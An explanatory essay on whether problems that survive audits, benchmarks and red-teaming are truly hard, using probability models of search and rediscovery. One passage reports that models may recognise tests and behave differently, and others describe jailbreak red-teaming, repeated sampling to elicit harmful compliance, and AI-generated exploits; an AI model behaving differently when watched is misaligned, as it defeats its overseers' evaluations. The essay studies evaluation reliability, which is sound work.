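# Does surviving earlier scrutiny make the remaining problems hard? Evidence from software security and AI evaluation

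## The inference and the ways an item can survive a search

People often judge how hard something is to find by how long it has escaped notice. When a flaw turns up in a program that experts have examined for twenty years, readers conclude that it was subtle. Similarly, if every AI model that tries a test question fails, the test's makers count the question as hard. In both cases, people reason that an item must be difficult because it remains after many have searched. An *item* is anything that a search may find or solve, and a *searcher* is the person, team, testing tool or AI model doing the search. A *survivor* is an item still unfound or unsolved after a search.

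Software developers know the optimistic version of this idea as Linus's law, which says that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." The programmer Eric Raymond formulated it in 1999 and named it after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. The inference reverses the law by concluding that a bug many people have missed cannot have been shallow.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) make this inference explicitly in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They tested a new model from the AI company Anthropic on operating systems, web browsers and other critical software, which they chose partly because auditors have examined these programs so often. They write that almost all the trivial bugs are gone and that what is left is "almost by definition, the kind of bug that is challenging to find". They therefore consider finding such bugs a good test of a model's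 ability.

If auditors cover the code evenly, they remove easy flaws faster than hard ones, so the remaining flaws are harder on average than the original ones. Any particular remaining flaw may still be easy, and the main problem with the inference is that it applies the average to individual flaws.

### Audited software, benchmarks and red-teaming

A *vulnerability* is a software flaw that an attacker could use, for instance to crash a machine or take control of it. Once public, it normally receives a CVE identifier, a number in a shared catalogue. It is a *zero-day* while the software's maker does not know about it. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues at Google (2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 78 the year before, in *Look What You Made Us Patch*. That figure includes only the ones that somebody caught in use. Nobody can count the ones still unnoticed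 in code, so people rely on indirect arguments about them.

Defenders look for vulnerabilities by reading code and by *fuzzing*, running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, many of them malformed, and watching for crashes. An ordinary test compares the program's output with the right answer, which somebody has to work out first. A fuzzer doesn't need the right answer, so it can try far more inputs, but it is poor at finding errors that produce a wrong result without a crash (Open Source Security Foundation glossary, *Fuzzing*).

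In AI, the inference is made about *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks on which developers compare models. *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark for materials research, contains 129 problems that no general-purpose model solved, and the paper presents that number as room for improvement. Such room helps distinguish between models. Two models that score 94.8% and 94.9% on an older materials test are 18.7 points apart on FrontierMat. The paper also checks whether individual problems separate strong models from weak ones. For 73% of the 177 problems that could be checked, models that did well on the rest of the test tended to do better on that problem too. The check requires scores that differ between models, so it provides no evidence that problems on which every model scored zero measure ability.

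NIST, the United States government's standards institute, defines *red-teaming* as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system (glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*). Testers act as attackers and may, for example, try "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to do what its safety training should prevent. Red teams have an advantage over benchmarks because they can fit their attacks to the system being tested (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Once the developer has dealt with what the testers found, the inference would be that any remaining failure takes unusual skill or luck to provoke.

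How well anyone can check the inference that surviving problems are hard depends on whether they can identify those problems. People can directly examine a benchmark question that all models fail. They learn that a vulnerability survived earlier searches only when a later searcher finds it, and then they reconstruct why the earlier searchers missed it. After red-teaming, nobody can identify the problems that remain.

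### Five reasons for survival

An item's *detection rate* is the chance, per unit of effort, that a given searcher finds it. People call an item difficult when this rate is low, and a low rate does keep items hidden. Suppose a program fails only when three rarely used settings are on together and a message arrives in the same millisecond as a shutdown. Thirty skilled auditors could each study the right file for a week and all miss the flaw. Carlini and colleagues call a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD quite subtle, and it may be of this kind.

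Other items survive because hardly anyone looked, even though many people could have. Suppose a software library has a million users, but one of its files converts an image format that went out of use in the 1990s, and nobody has opened that file since its author left. A mistake in the tenth line could survive there even if any student who read it would spot it. *Bug finding is slow in spite of many eyeballs* (2015), a blog post on Linus's law, describes this as common in practice. Many bugs are never seen by the reviewers the law assumes, and are found when someone runs into a problem and is annoyed enough to track down the cause.

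Deliberate searches also have an uneven *search profile*, which is how effort is spread over places and methods. In the Anthropic tests, the model first ranked each project's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs. The search started with the files ranked 5, so a flaw in a file ranked 1 would get attention last, if at all. Even a count of attempts can overstate effort. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) draws on the production records of a benchmark for AI agents and describes a task with eighteen failed attempts. All eighteen ended in an infrastructure failure before the agent did any substantive work, so the task scored 0% even though almost no effort had gone into the problem itself.

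An item can also survive many searches because they share a blind spot. Suppose a login page accepts a single blank space as anyone's password. Twelve teams fuzz the page for a year and report nothing, because they are looking for crashes and it never crashes. A thirteenth team reads the code and finds the flaw within hours. Because the first twelve teams all used the same method, their searches amounted to little more than one.

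AI models are prone to missing the same items because their training data stop at some date. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put 305 closed questions to fifteen models. Only five were missed by all fifteen, and some of the hardest questions depended on court rulings too recent for the training data. A lawyer who has the ruling might find such a question easy. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) similarly argues that repeating a red-team exercise need not widen its coverage if the organisers put the team together in the same way. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may then behave differently, which could hide the same failure from every tester.

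Some flaws also survive by chance. If a program has 10,000 simple flaws, and a year of audits has a 99% chance of finding each one, about 100 will remain, and they will be just as simple as the 9,900 that were found. If the program also has 50 subtle flaws and the audits find ten of them, 40 subtle flaws will remain alongside the 100 simple ones. Most of the surviving flaws are then simple, even though a subtle flaw was eighty times as likely to survive.

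Last, the item may be invalid. If a quiz's answer key gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, every model that answers Canberra will be marked wrong. No model can correctly answer a question about an attached contract if nobody attached the contract. Invalid items are common enough to matter. *MMGist* (2026) examined 695 questions about images that twelve models had all failed, and confirmed by hand that 27.8% were defective. Reported software flaws are less likely to be invalid, at least where a tool can verify them mechanically. When Carlini and colleagues used an earlier model to find memory errors in the browser Firefox, all 112 bugs they reported were real.

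These reasons can overlap. The flaw in the unread file might also be subtle, but its survival is not evidence of that, because nobody had searched the file.

### Difficult for whom

A fuzzer would almost never find the login flaw, while a person reading the code usually would. How difficult the flaw is to find therefore depends on the searcher, the method and the budget.

A change of searcher can be enough to solve a problem that survived earlier searches. Carlini and colleagues asked two Anthropic models to turn known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The older model, Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks from the same set of flaws. The test covered exploiting flaws, not finding them, but it shows how quickly a task that almost nobody can do can become feasible when the searchers are AI models.

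The token budget matters as much. For each task that some agent had passed, Lue Chee Lip and colleagues found the recorded success that used the fewest output tokens (the small pieces of text a model produces). The median was 24,829 tokens for tasks that agents rarely passed and 12,388 for tasks they passed more often. If the testers had stopped every attempt at 15,000 tokens, at least half of the rarely passed tasks would have lost every recorded success and joined the list of unsolved tasks, while at least half of the easier group would have stayed off it. Agents might have used fewer tokens under such a limit, and token counts partly reflect how wordy a model is. Still, which tasks count as unsolved depends partly on how many tokens the testers allow.

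### Locating an item and recognising it

An item may survive many searches because it is hard to find or because it is hard to recognise as a problem. A misprinted digit in a 900-page book of tables might take weeks to find, but only a second to recognise once someone points at it. With a forged signature, everyone can know where it is while few can tell that it is forged.

*Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for software. In many security tests, a model receives a piece of code and has to say whether it is vulnerable, which measures recognition. This benchmark instead measures whether the model can find the relevant code. It uses 500 real vulnerabilities from 290 code repositories. For each one, the model receives a general description of the type of weakness and read-only access to the whole repository as it stood just before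 the fix, and has to name the files that the fix changed.

The best of 27 models scored 0.229 on a scale where 1 means naming all the right files and no others. In 38.4% of the tasks, no model named a single correct file. Scores fell as repositories grew and as the relevant code was more scattered, which suggests that the amount of code to search is part of the difficulty. Each model had only 15 terminal commands to explore repositories of up to 840 megabytes, so the flaws they missed had survived only a brief search. Some flaws may also have counted as missed because of the scoring rule, which gives no credit for naming the file where a flaw does its damage unless the fix changed that file. Because the models always had to search a whole repository, the results don't show how many of the missed flaws they would have recognised if given the right file.

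How long an item is likely to survive depends on whether it is hard to locate or hard to recognise. If it is hard only to locate, anyone with the resources to look everywhere can find it. Carlini and colleagues ran many copies of their model in parallel, each on a different file, which removed much of the work of locating flaws but not the work of recognising them. Finding an item that is hard to recognise takes a better searcher or a different method. The two kinds of difficulty are hard to tell apart in hindsight, because a flaw looks obvious to someone reading a report that has already located it.

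A model answering a benchmark question usually has little to locate, because it is given the question. Red-teamers have to both find a prompt that produces a harmful answer and recognize the answer as harmful. Recognizing it is often easy, but finding the prompt is harder because there are more possible prompts than anyone could try.

### What rests on the inference

Keeping a vulnerability private until a fix is ready makes sense if attackers are unlikely to find it in the meantime. Under an earlier version of the Linux kernel's *Security bugs* guidelines, finders reported privately unless the flaw was already public or trivial to discover, for example with a scanner that anyone could run again. In May 2026, Tarreau (2026) proposed a stricter rule in *Documentation*, a message to the kernel's mailing list. The rule, since added to *Security bugs*, is that anyone who finds a bug with the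 help of AI must treat it as public, though they should still withhold the code that triggers it. The stated reason is that, in the security team's experience, several researchers find such bugs at about the same time, often on the same day. The rule makes no exception for bugs that went unnoticed for years, which implies that a bug's past survival is no assurance that someone else won't find it soon.

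Similarly, a bank choosing between a thirty-year-old software library and a new one may prefer the old one because it assumes that any remaining flaws must be hard to find. That reasoning is sound if people have searched the library thoroughly for flaws, but not if they have only used it.

For benchmarks, the inference affects whether we think a test can still measure progress. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) shows how badly it can go wrong. Experts re-graded six physics benchmarks and traced 63% of the error cases they audited to faults in the benchmarks. The model GPT-5.6-Sol solved over 90% of the corrected questions within four attempts, so much of the apparent room for improvement was due to these faults.

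The decision with the most at stake is whether to release a model, and companies and governments base it partly on tests of this sort, according to Bengio and colleagues. They warn that a red team's failure to identify a risk does not mean the risk is low. What a team finds depends on its members, their instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use. A final round that finds little may therefore reflect the team's limits, and does not prove that only obscure failures remain.

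## What probability models say about survivors

A red team finding nothing in its last round and a software flaw going unnoticed for twenty years are both examples of unsuccessful search. Simple probability models show when an unsuccessful search is good evidence that the surviving problems are hard to find, and what else one has to know before concluding that.

### One item and one search

Suppose a searcher finds an item at a constant detection rate r per unit of effort. The item survives a total effort E with probability exp(−rE), because it must survive each small slice of effort and those chances multiply. For example, at a rate of 0.5 per week, a flaw has a 37% chance of surviving two weeks of searching and a 5% chance of surviving six.

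The formula contains rate and effort only as a product, so a flaw with rate 1 that receives 3 units of effort has the same 5% chance of surviving as a flaw with rate 0.01 that receives 300 units. Someone who knows only that a flaw survived cannot tell which of the two it is. To learn the rate, they need a separate record of the effort. A program's age is a poor substitute because some of its files may have gone unread.

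Most programs contain both easy and difficult flaws, and searching removes the easy ones faster. Suppose a program has 900 easy flaws, each found at a rate of 1 per unit of effort, and 100 difficult ones, each found at a rate of 0.01. If auditors spend 3 units of effort on every part of the code, about 45 easy flaws and 97 difficult ones survive. The share of flaws that are difficult rises from 10% to 68%.

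Now suppose the auditors spend the same total effort unevenly, with 6 units on half of the code and none on the rest. About 451 easy flaws and 97 difficult ones survive, so only 18% of the survivors are difficult. The number of difficult survivors has hardly changed, because neither plan comes close to finding them all. The extra easy survivors are almost all in the half that nobody searched. In the searched half, 47 of the 48 survivors are difficult, so knowing which half a flaw came from supports a much firmer conclusion about its difficulty than knowing only the total effort.

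When search effort is spread evenly, the odds that a surviving flaw is difficult equal the starting odds multiplied by exp((r₁ − r₂)E), where r₁ and r₂ are the rates at which easy and difficult flaws are found and E is the effort spent. In the example, each further unit of effort multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so 23% of the survivors are difficult after one unit and 98% are after six.

All of this assumes that the detection rate stays constant and that each unit of effort gives a fresh chance of success. A scanner with fixed rules doesn't meet these assumptions. If its first run misses a flaw, the next ninety-nine runs on the same code will miss it too and add nothing to E. When people search, the detection rate can rise as they learn the code or switch to a better tool. In either case, the number of hours or runs does not accurately measure the effort that the flaw has withstood.

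### The failures that remain after testing

Reliability engineers want to know how often a program will fail after testing ends. In their models, developers find a flaw when they run the program and some input triggers a failure, and they then fix it. A flaw's detection rate therefore equals the rate at which it causes failures.

*A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) derives an upper limit on a program's expected failure rate after testing. A flaw with failure rate λ is still present after testing time t with probability exp(−λt), so on average it adds λ·exp(−λt) to the program's failure rate. This contribution is small when λ is large, because the flaw is almost certainly gone, and when λ is tiny, because the flaw is probably still there but hardly ever causes a failure. It is greatest at λ = 1/t, where its derivative, exp(−λt)(1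 − λt), is zero, and its value there is 1/(et), with e about 2.718. A program that started with N flaws therefore has an expected failure rate of at most N/(et), whatever the rates of the individual flaws.

With 100 flaws and 10,000 hours of testing, the upper limit is 0.0037 failures per hour, or one failure per 272 hours. A program can reach that limit only if every flaw causes one failure per 10,000 hours, in which case about 37 flaws remain after testing. Real flaws vary in how often they cause failures. If their rates span five orders of magnitude, Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that the limit overstates the program's failure rate by a factor of about four at most.

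The derivation assumes that the mix of inputs stays the same, that developers fix each flaw the first time it causes a failure, and that fixing one flaw doesn't affect the others. But developers often need to see several failures before they understand the cause. If they need three, the limit triples, to one failure per 91 hours in the example.

Bad fixes do less lasting damage, because further testing can expose the flaws they introduce just as it exposed the old ones. In one experimental data set with 31 known flaws, only one time to failure fell far below the predicted minimum. The flaw responsible had been introduced by a correction, and reliability went on growing much as before.

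A changing mix of inputs is a more serious problem. In records of a telephone switch, the average time between failures was sometimes more than ten times the guaranteed minimum. But low values also appeared after long use, apparently when operators installed the switch at new sites and used it in new ways. The comparison also needed a value for N, which nobody knew, so Bishop and Bloomfield set it at one and a half times the number of known flaws.

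Even where the assumptions hold, the limit concerns failures in ordinary use. Customers almost never enter a blank space as a password, so the flaw in the login page that accepts one might cause one failure in 100,000 hours and survive years of use. An attacker who thinks of trying a blank space would find the flaw in a few seconds. Long use therefore shows that the remaining flaws rarely affect users, but not that they are hard to find.

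### Why large programs improve slowly

If a program had one flaw, the chance of a failed test would fall exponentially as testing went on. In large programs it falls far more slowly, roughly as k/t, where t is the number of tests so far and k is a constant. Edward Adams first measured this pattern in IBM's mainframe operating systems. In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species, and the limits of software reliability*, Brady, Anderson and Ball explain how the exponential declines for many individual flaws can add up to this slower decline.

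This happens because flaws cause failures at very different rates. Suppose that each tenfold range of rates holds about the same number of flaws, with as many between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Testing removes the frequent ones first. After 1,000 tests, most flaws that affect more than one test in 1,000 are gone, and those with rates near 1 in 1,000 cause most of the remaining failures. After 10,000 tests, flaws with rates near 1 in 10,000 cause most of them. If the density of flaws at rate ε is k/ε, integrating ε·(k/ε)·exp(−εt) over all rates gives an expected failure rate of k/t after t tests.

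Each tenfold increase in testing then finds the same number of flaws, about 2.3k. With k = 10, testers find 23 flaws between the 1,000th and the 10,000th test and need another 90,000 tests to find the next 23. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that the range of rates in Adams's data extends down to flaws that each occurred about once in 5,000 years of running, and that these rarest flaws made up a third of all those uncovered. People find such flaws only because many machines run the same software.

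So far this supports the inference from survival to difficulty, since the flaws that remain after t tests are mostly ones that fewer than one test in t would trigger. But the rate in question is the rate under those particular tests. Brady and colleagues put this in the form of a "Murphy's law": testing removes the smallest number of flaws consistent with the tests that the program passes. Developers fix a flaw when a test exposes it and have no occasion to fix one that no test exposes. The finished program therefore still contains every flaw that its tests allow. (The formal proof borrows from thermodynamics. Strictly, it shows that for a given failure rate an entropy is at its maximum, which is not quite the same as the number of flaws.)

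How much a team can infer from a low failure rate depends on which parts of the program it tested. A team that runs 1,000 tests on one tenth of a uniform program will see the same low failure rate as a team that runs 10,000 tests across all of it, but the first team leaves nine tenths of the program as faulty as it was at the start. Brady and colleagues conclude that a tester's results give almost no information about how the program will perform for a customer. In their experience, a debugging team soon finds few new flaws, and then another tester takes over and quickly finds several important ones. They give no counts, but the model predicts this if the second tester has a different search profile. They recommend that testers work at the same time rather than one after another, because each will then find flaws more often.

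AI models that try the same problems repeatedly show a similar pattern. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) analysed language models' repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems and repeated attempts to make models comply with 159 harmful prompts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. The share of problems still unsolved usually fell much more slowly, as a power of k. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that this slower decline requires enough problems with p close to zero.

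The arithmetic is simplest if the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is then 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. A problem that has survived 99 attempts has, on average, about a 1% chance of being solved on the next one, compared with 50% for a problem nobody has tried. Survival is strong evidence of difficulty here because every problem received the same known number of attempts.

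Survival is still only evidence about that model, and it does not show how low p is. A problem with p = 0.001 has a 90% chance of surviving 100 attempts, so it looks much like one with p = 0. A problem with p = 0 may be beyond the model's ability, or the answer key may be wrong. Not every set of items leaves a long tail. One model in the data, Llama 3 8B, complied with every harmful prompt within the allowed number of attempts, and the share of prompts it had not complied with after k attempts fell faster than any power of k.

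### When the search profile changes

*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) calculates how much the N/(et) limit worsens when users run different parts of a program from those the testers ran. Its simplest example has three blocks of ten lines each. The first block always runs, followed by either the second or the third. During testing, 99% of inputs run the second block and 1% run the third. Afterwards, users run those two blocks equally often.

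For each block, the limit rises or falls with the ratio of use to testing. The ratio is 1 for the shared block, about 0.5 for the well-tested branch and 50 for the neglected one. The average over the three blocks is 17.2, so a program with a guaranteed minimum of 272 hours between failures when used as the testers used it would have a guaranteed minimum of only about 16 hours under the new pattern of use.

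If the two profiles are exchanged, so that testers split their inputs evenly and users take one branch 99% of the time, the ratios average to exactly 1 and nothing gets worse. Testing evenly protects against a change in use for the same reason that it supported the inference in the example of the 1,000 flaws.

The effect can be much larger in a real program. Bishop examined software that decides when to shut down a nuclear reactor. When test inputs clustered around the middle of their range, six of the 140 reachable blocks of code never ran in 10,000 tests. Switching to inputs clustered at the extremes raised the predicted limit 346-fold. When the test inputs were instead spread uniformly over the range, the worst switch he tried raised the limit by 21%. He also measured how often each of 12 known flaws caused failures under different inputs. From these rates he calculated that moving from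 central to uniform inputs would raise failures sharply but leave them below the rescaled limit.

Bishop assumes that each flaw sits in a single block, that every line is equally likely to contain one, and that a flaw causes failures in proportion to how often its block runs. He says the last assumption is open to challenge. If a block fails only when a temperature reading is exactly zero, users can make it fail more often by supplying more zeros, even if the block runs no more often. Attackers do this by choosing the one input that triggers the flaw, so an average over blocks doesn't limit what they can do.

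### Several searchers who miss the same items

Suppose ten teams search a program and each misses half of its flaws. If their misses were independent, a flaw would escape all ten with probability 0.5^10, or about 0.001. Anyone who found such a flaw would have good reason to think it extraordinary.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, showed why this figure is too low. They studied a way of making software safer in which several teams write the same program separately and a majority vote decides its output. This works well only if the programs rarely fail on the same input. Eckhardt and Lee defined a function that gives the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on a given input. The equivalent for searches is the *difficulty function* θ, which gives the probability that a randomly chosen searcher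 misses a given item.

If a searcher misses a particular item with probability θ, two such searchers working independently both miss it with probability θ². For an item picked at random, the probability that both miss it is the average of θ² over all items, which equals the square of the average of θ plus the variance of θ. Multiplying the two average miss rates leaves out the variance, so the result is correct only if all items are equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications.

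If half of the items have a miss rate of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.16. Two searchers then both miss a random item with probability 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41, compared with 0.25 under independence. The error from assuming independence grows with the number of searchers. Ten searchers all miss a random item with probability about 0.17, roughly 180 times the probability under independence. If the miss rates were 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the probability for two searchers would be 0.26, almost the same as under independence, but the probability for ten would still be about three times as high. The same dependence distorts estimates of how many flaws remain when those estimates are based on the overlap between two searches.

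In the example with rates of 0.9 and 0.1, practically every item that escapes all ten searchers is of the difficult kind. To that extent the model supports the inference. But θ describes a whole population of searchers, and a miss rate of 0.9 can arise in two ways. Every searcher may have a one-in-ten chance of noticing the flaw, or one searcher in ten may use a tool that always exposes it while the other nine use tools that never will. Ten randomly chosen searchers all miss the flaw with probability 0.35 in either case, even though in the second case it is trivial to find with the right tool. If a searcher who has already missed the flaw tries ten more times, the probability of missing it every time is again 0.35 in the first case but 1 in the second.

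The model also assumes that organisers draw searchers at random and that the searchers work separately. In practice, a company may hire all its auditors from the same few firms, and those auditors may read one another's reports and run the same fuzzer. Each of these makes shared misses more common than the formula implies. In addition, θ is rarely known. In their review, Littlewood and colleagues point out that measuring it for a new program would require many independently written versions of that program.

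Experiments confirm that programs written independently do not fail independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same missile-defence program and ran all the versions on a million inputs. Two or more versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the initial tests. At least two of these programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

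Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Ambiguity matters for survivors because an ambiguous question can defeat every searcher without being deep. Despite the shared errors, a vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. Both experiments concern writing programs, so they show that separate workers err together but don't measure how often separate searchers do.

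### Methods with opposite weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's result applies to searchers drawn from a single population. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended it to groups that use different methods, each with its own difficulty function. The probability that one searcher from each group misses a random item is the product of the two average miss rates plus the *covariance* of the two functions, a measure of whether they rise and fall together. The covariance is negative if one method tends to find the items that the other tends to miss.

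In the example with rates of 0.9 and 0.1, a second method could miss the first kind of item with probability 0.1 and the second kind with probability 0.9. Each method would miss half of all items on average, but the probability that both miss any given item would be 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. One searcher using each method would therefore leave 9% of the items, fewer than the 25% expected under independence and the 41% left by two searchers using the same method.

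When two searchers use the same method, almost all the items they both miss are difficult for that method, but the other method would find nine out of ten of them. When the searchers use different methods, half the items they both miss are difficult for one method and half for the other. Each of these items escaped a method that usually finds items like it, so it survived partly by luck.

How often methods complement each other this well is an empirical question. Littlewood and colleagues mention an experiment with planted errors in which the covariance was negative, but they call the case rather contrived. The covariance was positive in Knight and Leveson's data. Littlewood and colleagues see no way at present to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project.

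Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) argue in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* that diversity is more promising for finding flaws than for writing programs. They took the model of program writing, replaced inputs with flaws and programmers with applications of a search method, and derived the same formulas. They also proved that if two methods are equally good when each is used twice, using each once is better than using either twice. This doesn't require a negative covariance, only that different flaws are hard to find with each method.

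Littlewood and colleagues used data from an earlier experiment on railway signalling, in which computer science students searched for flaws. The experimenters planted eight flaws in each of two simulated programs. Twenty-seven students read the code, and 36 tested how the programs behaved. For each flaw, the share of students in a group who missed it is an estimate of how hard it was to find by that method. Littlewood and colleagues used these shares to estimate what pairs of searchers would miss.

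| Searchers | Estimated share of flaws missed by both | Share if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkers | 24.4% | 18.1% |
| Two testers | 30.6% | 23.3% |
| One checker and one tester | 18.9% | 20.6% |

Two searchers using the same method found fewer flaws than they would have if their misses were independent, and a tester paired with a checker found slightly more. Some flaws were hard to find with one method and easier with the other. Testers missed one flaw 94% of the time, while checkers missed it only 15% of the time. At those rates, ten testers would more likely than not all miss the flaw, and a single checker would then have an 85% chance of finding it. Checkers missed another flaw 81% of the time, while testers missed it only 28% of the time.

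Part of the difference came from the type of flaw. Checkers missed 70% of the flaws in code that used labels for train routes, and testers missed 29% of them. Checkers missed 33% of all other flaws, and testers missed 55%. A different mix of flaws can therefore change which pair is best. If half of the flaws had involved route labels instead of a quarter, two testers would have missed 19.2% and the mixed pair 19.4%, even though the covariance would still have been negative.

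These numbers are small. The covariance was clearly negative in one program and slightly positive in the other, and the estimates for pairs come from individual miss rates because the students did not work in pairs. The experimenters also chose flaws that people had already found in real signalling projects, and made sure that either method could detect each one. The experiment therefore shows how different methods complement each other on findable flaws, but not how they would do on flaws that had escaped everyone.

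### AI models as searchers

AI models can run more searches than any team of people could, but they may share weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

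Some of that agreement could arise because the same questions mislead everyone. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, after allowing for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. Similarity increased only slightly on harder questions, so the paper concludes that difficulty is not the main reason for the trend. If the trend continues, a question that ten leading models fail will have withstood less effort than ten independent attempts.

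Models still complement one another in searches for vulnerabilities. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) gave small, cheap models the files that contained 95 known vulnerabilities. Four passes by the best model found 65 of them, while one pass by each of the four leading models would find 68 on average. Using different models helped only slightly here, perhaps because the other three were weaker than the best one.

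The differences were larger in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), which ran 24 model configurations twice each on real software. Together, the configurations found 265 distinct security flaws that outside evidence confirmed. The best configuration found 160 of them in its two runs. The other 105 survived both of those runs but were found by other configurations.

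## How often separate searchers find the same vulnerability

When two or more parties independently find the same vulnerability, security researchers call it *rediscovery*, or a collision. In the experiment with 24 model configurations, the same researchers ran every search, so they could see which flaws several searchers found. Elsewhere, an overlap usually becomes known only when two people report the same flaw to the software maker before the fix is released.

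Rediscovery is a second measure of how hard a flaw is to find. Suppose a flaw sits in a popular program for fifteen years, until somebody finds it in March. If it lasted because it is hard to find, a second searcher is unlikely to find it in April. But if it lasted because nobody had read that file, or because the right tool came out only in February, a second searcher may well find it within weeks. Frequent rediscovery of old flaws is therefore evidence against inferring from a flaw's survival that it is hard to find.

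Rare rediscovery is weak evidence that the remaining flaws are hard to find. Suppose two companies search a program for a year, and each has a 5% chance of finding any given flaw. If the program has 20 flaws, each company finds about one a year, so finding a flaw is hard work. If it has 2,000 flaws, each company finds about 100 a year, or two a week. In both programs, each company has a 5% chance of finding a flaw that the other has found. In the second program, a typical flaw survives because there are so many others, and it might be obvious to anyone who read the right line. The two companies may also rarely find the same flaws because they search different parts of the code.

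### Estimating the number of flaws from the overlap

The number of flaws each searcher found and the overlap between their findings can be combined to estimate the total number of flaws. Biologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to count fish. They mark one catch, release it, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

Suppose one finder has found 100 flaws in a program, another has found 80, and 5 are on both lists. If the second finder's flaws are a random sample of all the flaws in the program, the first finder should have found about the same share of all the flaws as of that sample. The first finder found 5 of the 80, or 6.25%, so 100 flaws should be about 6.25% of the total, which gives an estimate of 1,600. In general, the estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap. The finders know 175 flaws between them, so about 1,425 would remain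 unfound. With so few shared flaws, chance can change the estimate a lot. Three shared flaws would have given about 2,700, and eight would have given 1,000.

The estimate is too low if the same flaws are easy for both finders. Suppose the program has 1,600 fairly easy flaws and another 10,000 so subtle that neither finder had a real chance of noticing them. The subtle flaws would not change either list, so the estimate would still be 1,600.

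The estimate is too high if the finders search mostly different parts of the program. Suppose the program has 200 flaws, half in its graphics code and half in its network code. The first finder searches the graphics code and finds all 100 of its flaws. The second finds 75 flaws in the network code and 5 in the graphics code. The finders' totals are again 100 and 80, with 5 flaws in common, so the estimate is 1,600, eight times the true number. Applying the method to the graphics code alone gives 100 × 5 / 5 = 100, which is correct, but that requires a record of where each finder looked.

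If two finders have average chances a and b of finding a flaw, and c is the covariance of their chances across the N flaws, the expected overlap is N(ab + c). The estimate of N is then about N·ab/(ab + c), which is too low when c is positive and too high when c is negative. The overlap alone isn't enough to determine the sign of c.

### Chance or similar minds

Security specialists debated this in June 2004 on the Cryptography mailing list, in a thread named after Eric Rescorla's paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?* The paper argued that hunting for flaws does little to reduce the number that remain. As part of his case, Rescorla (2004) told the list that if a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw and tells nobody, there is no reason to expect any break-ins as a result. The programmer Thor Lancelot Simon objected that this could be true only if the flaws he found were uncorrelated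 with those other people were likely to find, and said that in his experience they were correlated.

Rescorla pointed out that fairly obvious and serious flaws often last for years in widely used code. He thought discovery "could be purely stochastic": anyone who looks at a section of code has some chance of finding the flaw in it, but there is a lot of code and the auditing is shallow. When another participant replied that people were finding these flaws, Rescorla answered that they were finding only some, and that five times as many of the same kind might remain in the code.

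Simon (2004) argued that people in the same field have similar mental tools and use them in similar ways. He often noticed a bug while reading code for another purpose, forgot to mention it, and then saw someone else discover it days, weeks or months later. He also audited large sections of code and saw others find or even exploit the same bugs while he tested his fixes. At least some of these people were his co-workers, who have reason to read the same files, so strangers probably find the same bugs less often.

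Rescorla then granted, for the sake of argument, that two people who audit the same section will find the same bugs. An obvious bug that has lasted for years must then be in a section that nobody audited properly. Such bugs turn up fairly often, so coverage must be poor, and two auditors will seldom audit the same section and find the same bugs. Rescorla did not think everyone was auditing the same few sections, because many of the long-lived obvious bugs were in obvious places, such as the code that interprets incoming network messages.

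Simon answered that interest in a piece of code comes in waves. Someone publishes a new technique or changes a specification, and the idea of looking there spreads through the community, slowly at first and then faster. Anyone who finds a flaw early in a wave should expect many others to search the same code after them. He also thought it would be very hard to tell from simple rediscovery rates whether he was right.

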